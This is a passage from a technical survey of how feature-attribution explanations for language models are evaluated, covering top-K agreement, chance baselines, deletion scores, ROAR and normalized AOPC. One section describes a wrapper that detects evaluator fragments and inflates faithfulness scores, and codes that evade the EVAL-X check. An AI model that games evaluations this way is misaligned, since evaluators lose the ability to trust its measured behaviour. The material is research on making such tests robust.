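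When an explanation consists of groups of words, K also counts groups instead of words. Ten pairs can involve as few as five words or as many as 20, and one word can support the prediction in one pair and oppose it in another. Highlighting every word in the top ten groups would give an unpredictable number of words and hide which ones belong together. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than separate attributions, and neither the SPEX paper nor the ProxySPEX paper reports a test of whether people can use them.

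## Comparing explainers by their top-K words

Measuring how well an explanation predicts a model takes many extra model runs. Counting how many of the top K features match between two explanations of the same output takes less compute. It also tests the part of an explanation that people use most. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly worked with explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. They typically looked at the top five to ten features. All but one thought that the sizes of attributions from different methods weren't comparable, so they judged conflict by which features ranked highest, their order and their signs.

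### Four ways to count a match

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into four measures. All four take the K features with the largest absolute attributions from each of two explanations, count the matches and divide by K.

- Feature agreement counts the features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts those that also hold the same position in both.
- Sign agreement counts those that appear in both lists with the same sign.
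- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

Suppose two explainers give these attributions for the review "Thin plot, superb acting", with K = 3:

| Position | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb, +0.50 | superb, +0.40 |
| 2 | thin, −0.30 | acting, +0.20 |
| 3 | acting, +0.10 | thin, +0.05 |

Feature agreement is 1, because the lists contain the same words. Sign agreement is 2/3, because "thin" counts against the prediction in one explanation and for it in the other. Only "superb" has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 1/3.

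### What practitioners did about conflicts

In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The network used seven features, such as age and number of prior crimes, to predict whether a defendant's risk score was high. In 68% of their answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

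When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input, a method that uses the network's gradients, only 7.0% of the time. Their main reasons were that they preferred a method's theory or that it was newer (33%), that the explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for tabular data (23%). Matching intuition tests plausibility, and the other two reasons do not depend on what the explanation contained.

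Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do, is therefore based on 12 of 14 people.

### Agreement by chance

Feature agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated explanations would match. If an explainer picks K of n words at random, it will share a fraction K/n of them, on average, with another explainer's top K. For a 20-word text, this is 25% at K = 5 and 75% at K = 15. At K = 15, even two rankings in opposite order share ten of their 15 words.

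By contrast, the expected rank agreement between two random rankings does not depend on K. With n words, the chance that both have the same word in a given position is 1/n, so the expected score is 5% for 20 words.

These baselines change how some of the results look. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues used K = 5 with only seven features, so chance alone gives a feature agreement of 71%, and no pair of explanations can score below 60%. They also explained a classifier of news sentences with K = 11, a quarter of the average sentence length, which makes chance about 25%. There, Gradient and Gradient × Input had a feature agreement of 0.61. One way to correct for chance is

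corrected agreement = (observed − K/n) / (1 − K/n)

which is 0 for random lists and 1 for identical ones. It turns 0.61 into about 0.48.

For most pairs of methods on the news sentences, rank agreement was below 0.1, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, but the lists had more in common than that suggests, because a word can appear in both lists at different positions.

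### Four reasons or a full ranking

The effect of chance is especially clear in a study of credit-risk models. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression model and an XGBoost model, which uses decision trees, to predict loan defaults from 24 features. They then gave language models a borrower's features, the predicted probability and the actual outcome, and asked the models to name the features that mattered most. The reference ranking was based on each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value for the logistic regression, and on SHAP values for XGBoost.

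When the prompt included the reference ranking, the language models copied it with only one wrong feature name in 3,000 outputs. Without it, they had to guess, because they couldn't vary the inputs and see how the credit model's output changed. Asked for the top four features of the logistic regression, GPT-4-turbo matched 19.9% of the reference on average, Gemini-2.5-Flash 6.7% and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 6.4%. Random lists would match 16.7%. Given two worked examples, GPT-4-turbo reached 51.5% for the logistic regression and 38.3% for XGBoost.

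Geng and colleagues also asked for a ranking of all 24 features. Gemini never returned a complete one. These are the results for GPT-4-turbo, with the chance level added:

| K | Chance | XGBoost, no examples | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.208 | 0.228 | 0.392 | 0.609 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.475 | 0.670 |
| 15 | 0.625 | 0.610 | 0.647 | 0.769 |
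| 20 | 0.833 | 0.821 | 0.827 | 0.947 |

In the XGBoost column, overlap rises from 23% to 82%, but it stays close to chance throughout. Someone who saw only the figure for K = 20 could easily mistake a random guess for a good explanation. Geng and colleagues recognize this and treat smaller values of K as more informative.

The low scores for the logistic regression may partly reflect its reference ranking, which is based on each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. This product measures influence relative to a value of zero. Unless the features are centred first, a feature with a large value for every borrower can rank near the top even though it hardly distinguishes between borrowers. A language model relying on general knowledge of lending would probably leave out such a feature, but could learn to include it from two examples.

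### Setting K separately for each sentence

A fixed K can also keep one token and drop another with a nearly equal attribution. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, instead use the attributions to determine K. They select each token whose attribution is higher than those of both its immediate neighbours and higher than the average for the whole input. K is the number of tokens selected.

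For example, an explainer might give these attributions:

| The | acting | is | superb | and | deeply | moving | throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The average is 0.16, and the rule selects "acting", "superb" and "moving", so K = 3. An ordinary top three would contain "deeply" instead of "acting". The rule skips "deeply" because its neighbour "moving" has a higher attribution. This spreads the selection across the sentence, but the rule can never select two adjacent words, which is a problem when those words interact, as in "never fails".

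Kamp and colleagues tested the rule on e-SNLI, whose sentence pairs have one of three labels: the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They explained a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, with LIME, PartitionSHAP and four methods that use gradients. Their measure, agreement@k, gives each token the share of methods that selected it, then averages over all tokens that at least one method selected. For two methods with lists of equal length and feature agreement a, this works out as

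agreement@k = 1 / (2 − a)

The score is therefore 0.5 when the lists have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical.

With a fixed K, LIME and PartitionSHAP agreed most, especially when K was small. Pairs that included Integrated Gradients or Gradient × Input agreed least. Setting K by the rule mainly helped these two methods. Summed over pairs of methods, the gain for Gradient × Input was 0.10 compared with K = 1 and 0.02 compared with K = 4. The largest gain for Integrated Gradients was 0.04. Neither method gained anything compared with a fixed K above 5.

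But the rule also selected the most tokens for these two methods. If two methods choose at random from the same 24 tokens, the expected agreement@k rises from about 0.55 to 0.59 when each chooses seven tokens instead of four, an increase as large as many of the reported gains.

### The 2024 refinement

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, tested for this effect by shuffling each method's attributions within a sentence, applying the rule to the shuffled copy and measuring its agreement with the original. A method should at least agree with other methods more than with its own shuffled copy.

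| Method | Tokens selected, 2023 rule | Agreement with shuffled copy | Agreement with other methods | Tokens selected, 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartitionSHAP | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.56–0.78 | 3.3 |
| LIME | 5.3 | 0.57 | 0.57–0.78 | 3.6 |
| Gradient | 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58–0.68 | 4.6 |
| Gradient × Input | 6.8 | 0.59 | 0.56–0.60 | 3.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.3 | 0.60 | 0.58–0.59 | 3.5 |
| Integrated Gradients × Input | 5.7 | 0.58 | 0.58–0.64 | 3.8 |

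Integrated Gradients agreed more with its shuffled copy than with any other method, and Gradient × Input's highest agreement with another method barely exceeded its baseline. The 2023 rule therefore gave no clear evidence that either method agreed with the others. LIME and PartitionSHAP had the highest score, 0.78, which corresponds to sharing about 72% of their tokens, far above chance.

Negative attributions caused part of the problem. When positive and negative values nearly cancel, the average is close to zero, so even weak positive peaks pass the threshold. The refined rule compares each peak with the average of the positive attributions only. This lowered K for every method except Gradient, which stayed at 4.6. All six values were then between 3.3 and 4.6, close to the four tokens that people had highlighted on average. All six methods also beat their shuffled baselines. Kamp and colleagues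 chose this threshold from 12 candidates using the same data, so a new dataset would be a stronger test.

The 2024 paper also compares methods by phrase. In two-word phrases such as "the ships", Gradient nearly always selected the noun, while Gradient × Input selected "the" about half the time. In those cases, the methods usually chose different words from the same phrase. Under the 2023 rule, average agreement rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases. Kamp and colleagues compare these scores with random baselines of 0.54 and 0.57, which suggests that methods agree better on phrases. But those baselines assume K = 4, and the rule usually selected more than four tokens. The shuffled baselines average about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, so agreement exceeds chance by about 0.03 in both cases.

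### Equal numbers of tokens

Explainers are harder to compare at the same K when one returns single words and another returns pairs of phrases. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) therefore match the number of distinct tokens instead of the number of items. They count the distinct tokens in the top K phrase pairs, then take enough single tokens or token pairs to reach the same total. If the top two phrase pairs contain nine distinct tokens, the evaluator also removes nine tokens when testing the other explanations.

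They applied this to BERT and BART, two small language models, on sentence pairs and fact-checking claims. Using three ways of computing attributions, they made 12 comparisons. They measured comprehensiveness by how often removing the selected tokens changed the model's label. Single tokens did best in seven comparisons and token pairs in five. They measured sufficiency by how often the selected tokens alone preserved the label, so higher is better, unlike in the definition used earlier. On this measure, phrase pairs did best in seven comparisons and single tokens in three.

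Without equal budgets, phrase pairs would have had the same advantage as the longer selections in the WikiBio test. Even with equal budgets, nine tokens in a few phrases form more readable text than nine scattered tokens, which may help explain the phrase pairs' higher sufficiency. Readers also have more items to interpret with nine separate words than with two pairs of phrases.

### Why agreement doesn't establish faithfulness

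Kamp and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that agreement between methods can serve as cautious evidence of faithfulness. A result is more likely to be right if methods that work in different ways all produce it, just as a scientific finding is more credible when different experiments confirm it. They add that some methods may agree because their designs are similar, which makes it difficult to choose a fair set of methods to compare.

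This difficulty is serious for black-box explainers. LIME and the SHAP methods all depend on how the model handles off-distribution inputs, so they can all make the same error. Methods can also favor the same kinds of word. If two explainers each choose four words at random from the eight nouns in a 24-word sentence, their lists share 50% of their words on average, compared with 17% if they choose from all 24 words. This overlap requires no information about the model. Favoring the same positions can also increase overlap. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the token-budget paper, reports that every method in a separate set of tests had a positional bias.

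Disagreement doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong either. Suppose a model gives a review a probability of 0.8 if it contains "superb" or "moving", and adds 0.1 if it contains "throughout". For the review "Superb, moving throughout", leave-one-out gives the three words scores of 0, 0 and 0.1, while their Shapley values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. At K = 1, the two methods select different words, even though each correctly calculates what it is designed to measure.

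The same caution applies when an evaluator compares an explainer with itself. One such test adds typing errors to an input and counts how often the top token changes. This top-token flip rate is 1 minus the average feature agreement at K = 1, so it is especially sensitive to near-ties, such as attributions of 0.31 and 0.30. If rankings of 20 words were unrelated, the flip rate would be 95%. An explainer that always ranked the first word highest would have a flip rate of zero, but it would be useless. Conversely, a faithful explanation would have to change if a misspelling of "superb" made the model rely on "moving" instead.

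### Testing the three factors a model cites

An evaluator must measure features' influence to know whether a top-K list contains the most influential ones. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models' explanations of their own decisions. It tested three Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, and it counts these eight configurations as eight models.

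In one task, the model matched a client with one of 13 financial advisors based on an 18-feature profile. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to override the model's safety rules. Each task had 100 synthetic inputs. The model cited the three factors that had influenced it most, choosing from a fixed list of names. Without this list, about 90% of the cited positions changed when the researchers repeated a query, partly because the model reworded its answers.

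Pawar and colleagues then gave each factor two scores, each based on three runs. The necessity score is the share of runs in which changing only that factor changes the decision. The sufficiency score is the share in which the decision stays the same when they keep that factor and remove or mask the others. For both scores, a higher value means the factor has more influence on the decision.

| Task and score | Correlation with the cited order | Cases where an uncited factor beats the weakest cited one |
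|---|---|---|
| Advisor, necessity | 0.35 | 57.6% |
| Advisor, sufficiency | 0.35 | 58.1% |
| Prompt risk, necessity | 0.43 | 25.8% |
| Prompt risk, sufficiency | 0.58 | 8.9% |

These Spearman correlations cover only three factors, so swapping two neighbours in an otherwise correct order lowers the value to 0.5. The order in which models cite factors therefore carries some information, but it isn't a reliable ranking.

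The percentages should also be compared with chance. Three features chosen at random from 18 would be the true top three only once in 816 tries, so without ties, an uncited feature would almost always score higher than a cited one. The models did much better than that, although ties explain part of the difference, because three runs allow only four possible scores. The lower rates for prompts don't necessarily mean better explanations. If a prompt has three risky passages and the model cites all of them, no uncited factor is left to score higher.

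The comparison also makes the cited features look weaker because, in the advisor task, it compares the strongest of 15 uncited features with the weakest of three cited ones. The three cited features had an average necessity of 0.584, slightly above the 0.561 of the three strongest uncited features. The cited features were influential, but the models often left out others that were about as influential.

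The results also show that explanations can agree without being faithful. In the advisor task, the four GPT-5.4 settings cited very similar features, with an average overlap of 0.827 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet an uncited feature had a higher sufficiency score than the weakest cited one in 76% of cases without reasoning and in 40% at the highest reasoning effort. More reasoning didn't steadily improve the order of the cited features.

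In an exploratory test, GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked all the available features for 40 clients. Average necessity fell from 0.359 at position 3 to 0.208 at position 4, which seems to support a cutoff at K = 3. But a cutoff that looks sensible on average can be wrong for most individual explanations. In 55% of the responses, a feature below position 3 had a higher necessity score than at least one of the top three.

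Measured influence also depends on how much the evaluator changes each factor. For two of the Claude models, Pawar and colleagues found that the top cited factor had an average necessity of 0.706 when they replaced a risky passage with one from a contrasting category. The average fell to 0.311 when they substituted a different passage of the same kind, and the three cited positions then scored almost the same.

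## Deletion scores and the ways they mislead

Like the necessity scores in the prompt-risk test, deletion scores depend on how the evaluator changes the input. They include comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the area under MExGen's deletion curve, and many of the rankings in earlier sections are based on them. Researchers still use them for language models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for example, replaces a prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-ranked sentence, and rates an explanation higher the faster the output's probability falls.

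### Searching for the highest score

A deletion score depends only on the order in which an explanation ranks the words, so a program can search for the order that scores best. Zhou and Shah did this in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) for a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model. They searched for the order that maximized comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over every K from zero to the sentence length.

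Zhou and Shah's sentences averaged 19 words, which can be ordered in about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways. They therefore used beam search, which builds the order one word at a time.

1. It tries each word in first place and measures the model's output without that word and with only that word.
2. It keeps the B best choices and drops the rest.
3. It extends each of these with every remaining word in second place, keeps the B best again, and continues until it has ranked all the words.

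With B = 1 and 19 words, this takes about 380 model calls. These are the results, with computing times for LIME and the search:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 4.75 |
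| Search, B = 1 | 0.717 | 0.020 | 0.697 | 0.38 |
| Search, B = 100 | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 4.37 |

Even the quickest search scored better than LIME in less than a tenth of the time. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts these scores as the measure of quality has no reason to prefer LIME. By the same reasoning, a researcher who would hesitate to show users the search's output doesn't fully believe that the score measures quality.

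Goodhart's law gives one reason to hesitate, since a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. The search might find words whose removal happens to change the model's output only in one particular fragment of the sentence. To test this, Zhou and Shah added random noise to each explanation's ranking. The search's explanations scored best even when the noise had a standard deviation of four places. They also did well on a measure the search had not optimized, the share of words an evaluator must remove before the label changes, which was 25.2% for the search and 28.1% for LIME.

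Other results were less favourable to the search. Its ranking correlated less closely than LIME's with the effects of removing each word alone (0.438 against 0.527). When Zhou and Shah planted telltale sentences in the training data, the search found the planted words more precisely than LIME if only one class had them (0.92 against 0.84), but less precisely if both classes did (0.67 against 0.72). The search also returns only an order, which makes it hard to choose K because a reader can't tell whether the first word matters slightly more than the second or ten times as much.

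Hase and colleagues also found that search methods outscored explanation methods, using more datasets and giving each method about 1,000 model runs. Their best search, which improves ten random selections of words in parallel, scored 72.8 percentage points for comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about documents, compared with 52.0 for LIME. Even random search, which draws sets of words and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

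The success of random search suggests that many different sets of words can preserve a prediction, so a good sufficiency score doesn't show which words the model relied on. On Evidence Inference, a set of questions about clinical trials, the best search reached a sufficiency of −20.8 points, which means the model was much more confident about the selected fragments than about the whole text. That score shouldn't count as preserving the model's original confidence.

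Some measures guarantee one method the top score, which makes them useless for comparing that method with others. Leave-one-out scores 1.0 on the correlation with single-word removals because it computes its attributions from those removals. Sarpong and Commey describe the same problem in tests that check whether attributions add up to the change in the model's output. Shapley values pass these tests by construction, whether or not they help predict anything else.

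A random order also scored higher than every explainer, at 0.599, on one of Zhou and Shah's measures. This measure inserts words from least to most important and gives a higher score when the model's output rises steadily. A random order probably does well because it spreads the rise more evenly, while a good ranking leaves the decisive words until last, so the output barely moves at first and then jumps.

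### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Zhou and Shah changed only the explanation. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) instead changed how the model responds to the fragments that an evaluator sends, while keeping its predictions and explanations for ordinary inputs the same.

This is possible because the fragments are easy to recognize. An explanation made up of the top 10% of words is a short list with little grammar, and the text without those words has gaps. Hsia and colleagues trained a second model to tell whether an input was an ordinary text, an explanation alone or a text with its explanation removed, and which label the explanation supported. They then put a wrapper around the original classifier that returns the classifier's own answer for ordinary texts. If the second model detects an explanation for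 "positive", the wrapper reports 100% confidence in "positive", and if it detects a text with that explanation removed, the wrapper reports 0%.

For instance, a classifier might give "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 once the evaluator removes the top words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.3. With the wrapper, the second figure drops to 0 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the highest value possible for that sentence. The table shows average comprehensiveness on film reviews and BoolQ:

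| Explanation | Film reviews | Film reviews, with wrapper | BoolQ | BoolQ, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words with the wrapper scored higher than any genuine explanation without it. The wrapper did not change the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, on these two datasets. On two others, the F1 score fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector sometimes misclassified an ordinary text as a fragment.

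Here the explanations come from the original classifier. If a user ran LIME on the wrapped classifier instead, LIME's masked inputs might trigger the detector and change the attributions. The result shows that two models can agree on every real review and still have very different deletion scores because they handle fragments differently, so a model's behaviour on ordinary text places almost no limit on its scores. Even without deliberate manipulation, ordinary differences in training could have a milder version of the same effect.

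EVAL-X, an earlier proposal, was supposed to prevent a different form of cheating. Some systems first select a few tokens from a text and then classify it from those tokens alone. The selector can learn a code, such as keeping a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. The classifier will then be accurate, but the selected tokens won't explain the label. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and their true labels, then checks how well it predicts the label from the selected tokens. If the selector used a code, the evaluator should predict poorly because it never learned that code.

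Hsia and colleagues beat this test in two ways. In the first, they took the classifier's predicted label and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data, without examining how the classifier had used them. They counted this code as detected only if the evaluator's accuracy was more than ten points below the classifier's own 92.5%. With ten words, the evaluator reached 83.7%, so the code went undetected. At K = 1 and K = 5, accuracy was only 61.5% and 77.6%, so whether EVAL-X detects the code depends on how many words the explanation may contain.

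The second way is to choose words based on the evaluator's output. With access to the evaluator, one can pick any single word that makes it output the desired label. To do without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of the evaluator and chose words by majority vote, which was enough to pass with explanations of 50 words or more.

Hsia and colleagues offer no replacement. They compare the situation to the search for a mathematical definition of privacy, in which several proposals failed before researchers settled on one. An evaluator could make fragments harder for the wrapper to detect by varying K and how words are removed, but a better detector might overcome that. A more basic fix is to make sure fragments are a normal kind of input for the model.

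### When removal damages the sentence

If a classifier becomes less confident about a review with half its words missing, the missing words may have been important, or the classifier may handle broken sentences badly. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019. Hase and colleagues consider it incomplete because, for one trained model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the output to change. Their own objection is that the size of the change depends on things people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

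They give the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain its output for "superb", the evaluator replaces the word with a mask, a placeholder token that never appeared in the training data. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the mask 0.90. The attribution is the difference, 0.05. If the same model were trained again from a different random starting point, it might give the mask 0.30, and the attribution would be 0.65. The model learned about "superb" from the data but learned nothing about the mask, so the two attributions differ largely by chance.

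Their remedy is to train the model on masked texts. Each text appears twice in its training batch, once in full and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, and both copies have the same label. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

It also lowered the deletion scores. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points on BoolQ, and from 33.9 to 22.1 on FEVER, a set of claims to check against evidence. Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that off-distribution inputs had inflated the original scores, since a model is easier to push towards 0% or 100% confidence on such inputs.

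Another possible reason is that training on fragments gives a model practice at finding the label in whatever words are left. Such a model may depend less on any particular word, in which case comprehensiveness would fall even if off-distribution inputs had caused no problem before.

For a user who can't retrain the model, the method of removing words matters more. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared the loss of accuracy. Using mask tokens and hiding words from the model's attention lowered accuracy the least. Deleting words lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than the best method for RoBERTa on short film reviews. Filling the gaps with plausible words and averaging the results produces the most natural text, but was often more than ten points worse than the best method. Perhaps the new words sometimes changed the meaning, for example by replacing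 "superb" with "terrible". A fluent replacement is therefore not necessarily neutral, which matters for methods such as LIME-LLM that use fluent replacements.

Training on masked text almost eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and if those changes are valid. Masking is valid if the model was trained on masked contexts. Ordinary deletion tests of most commercial language models would probably fail this condition, and someone with only API access can't retrain the model to meet it.

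### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different repair called ROAR, short for remove and retrain. The evaluator deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test input, then trains a new model on what remains. If the new model is much less accurate, the deleted features must have been informative. Because the new model was trained on incomplete inputs, they are no longer off-distribution. Under ROAR, many popular explainers did no better than a random ranking of the features.

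Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that this verdict is partly due to an error in the test. They trace the error to features with negative attributions, which ROAR leaves in place because it deletes the highest-ranked features first.

Suppose every review in a dataset contains both "superb" and "dull", and an explainer correctly reports that "superb" supports the positive label and "dull" the negative one. ROAR deletes "superb" from the positive reviews and "dull" from the negative reviews. Of the two words, positive reviews now contain only "dull" and negative reviews only "superb", so a new model can reach perfect accuracy by associating "dull" with the positive label and "superb" with the negative one. Under ROAR, this accuracy would worsen the explainer's score, even though its explanation was correct.

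The same problem can arise less obviously with more than two classes. A feature can raise the model's internal score for a class and still have a negative attribution for that class's probability, because it raises the scores of other classes more. Cai and colleagues prove that such features occur and show that they remain useful to a retrained model.

Their fix is to keep the top-ranked features and delete the rest, so that higher accuracy means a better explanation. They also reduce computation by adjusting the original model instead of training a new one. The fastest version updates only the final layer, using 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, which makes it about 100 times faster. The adjusted model also stays closer to the model being explained. Hase et al. and Hsia et al. had both objected to full retraining because it produces a different model.

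Cai and colleagues tested three explainers that use gradients on small image datasets, deleting 90% of each image. All three did worse than random under ROAR. When they kept the top features instead, Integrated Gradients came first every time, as they had expected from theory. They use this agreement as their main evidence that the repaired test works, but the reasoning is partly circular, because such tests are meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. On SwinT, a larger image model, Integrated Gradients did little better than random. Cai and colleagues accepted that result and looked for the fault in the explainer.

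A test that keeps the top features may also allow the trick that EVAL-X was meant to stop. If an explainer ranked "the" first in positive reviews and "a" first in negative ones, a model retrained on the top word could learn to predict the sentiment from it. Cai and colleagues also run a second test that deletes the features with the largest absolute attributions, which might expose the trick because the informative words would remain. They ran no experiments on text and tested no black-box explainers. Even their least computationally demanding version requires access to the model's final layer and explanations for a tenth of the training set, which would take a lot of computation with LIME.

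### Models with different limits

The best possible deletion score also differs between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with four small models, each of which takes four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 when all are present. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in output as the evaluator removes the features one at a time. Removing them from most to least important gives comprehensiveness, averaged over every K, and the reverse order gives a form of sufficiency. The lowest and highest values in the table are the limits for any ranking.

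| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The first two models add up their features, so their correct attributions are known exactly. A perfect explanation scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one feature. For the "or" model, the best ranking scores 0.60, which is lower than the 0.65 that the worst ranking scores for the "and" model. Comparing these two scores would make the worse explanation seem more faithful.

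The same happens with real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues correct for this with

normalized AOPC = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For longer texts, they find the two limits with Zhou and Shah's beam search, the same search that made the score look too easy to optimize. On a data-centre graphics processor, it took about a minute for a text with 100 features and B = 5, and about ten minutes for 512 tokens. For news articles, the limits did not settle until B = 1,000, possibly because some words in them matter only in combination.

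The correction is undefined when every deletion order gives the same AOPC. The AOPC is always 0.5 for "Superb, moving" and always 1 for "Not bad", so the lowest and highest scores are equal and the formula divides zero by zero. This is reasonable, because no ranking of interchangeable words is better than another, but an evaluator has to decide what to do with such inputs.

Edin and colleagues then measured how much the correction changed existing rankings. They used Kendall correlation, which measures agreement between rankings on the same scale as Spearman correlation.

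| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Explainers, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Explainers, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Rankings of explainers for the same model changed little, while rankings of models often changed a lot. The study covered only 12 models across all five datasets, so each ranking of models is short and a single swap can change the coefficient considerably.

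Edin and colleagues list 11 published studies that compare uncorrected scores across models. One is by Hase and colleagues, who report that comprehensiveness dropped after training on masked text. The best search method in their study gives a rough estimate of the highest possible score. On BoolQ, this estimate fell from 72.8 to 47.8 points after the training. LIME's score fell too, but it rose from 71% to 76% of the estimate. This percentage also rose slightly on three of the other four datasets in their main results, and fell on SNLI. By this measure, training on masked text mostly changed the range of possible scores and had little effect on how close LIME came to the maximum.

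### Explainers with different amounts of retained text

Scores for different explainers of the same model may also not be comparable if the test lets one explainer keep more text than another. With an ordinary top K, an evaluator can prevent this by fixing the number of tokens kept, as in the comparison of single words with phrase pairs. The problem is harder to see in soft tests, which use the sizes of the attributions as well as their order.

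Two such tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, are soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, meant to avoid the abrupt gaps of ordinary deletion. The evaluator scales attributions to between 0 and 1 and uses each one as a probability. For Soft-NS, a token with an attribution of 0.8 stays in the input 80% of the time, and its internal vector is set to zero the rest of the time. For Soft-NC, the same token is removed 80% of the time. Both tests compare the resulting change in the model's next-token probabilities with the change from zeroing the whole input.

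Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that methods with larger attributions keep more text and can score better for that reason alone. In a comparison of eight methods using Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, random attributions kept 80 tokens on average and had the second-best Soft-NS, at 0.132 (higher is better). Integrated Gradients kept 18 tokens and scored 0.089, and Value Zeroing kept 8 and scored 0.032.

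Their corrected versions, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise every attribution to a power α, chosen so that the resulting values average to a target π. For example, attributions of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 tokens on average. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 tokens on average and preserve the order of importance. Each method gets its own α, so all of them keep the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

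After the correction, random attributions had the lowest average π-Soft-NS for both Llama and Mistral-7B. Most other methods scored similarly, and none was clearly best. Grad-ELLM, an explainer Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper, had the highest average π-Soft-NC. For one of the two models, this lead depends entirely on BoolQ, where scores reach 2.4 but stay below 1 on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, below Value Zeroing and attention at 0.57 each. Holding the amount of retained text equal therefore doesn't put different datasets on the same scale.

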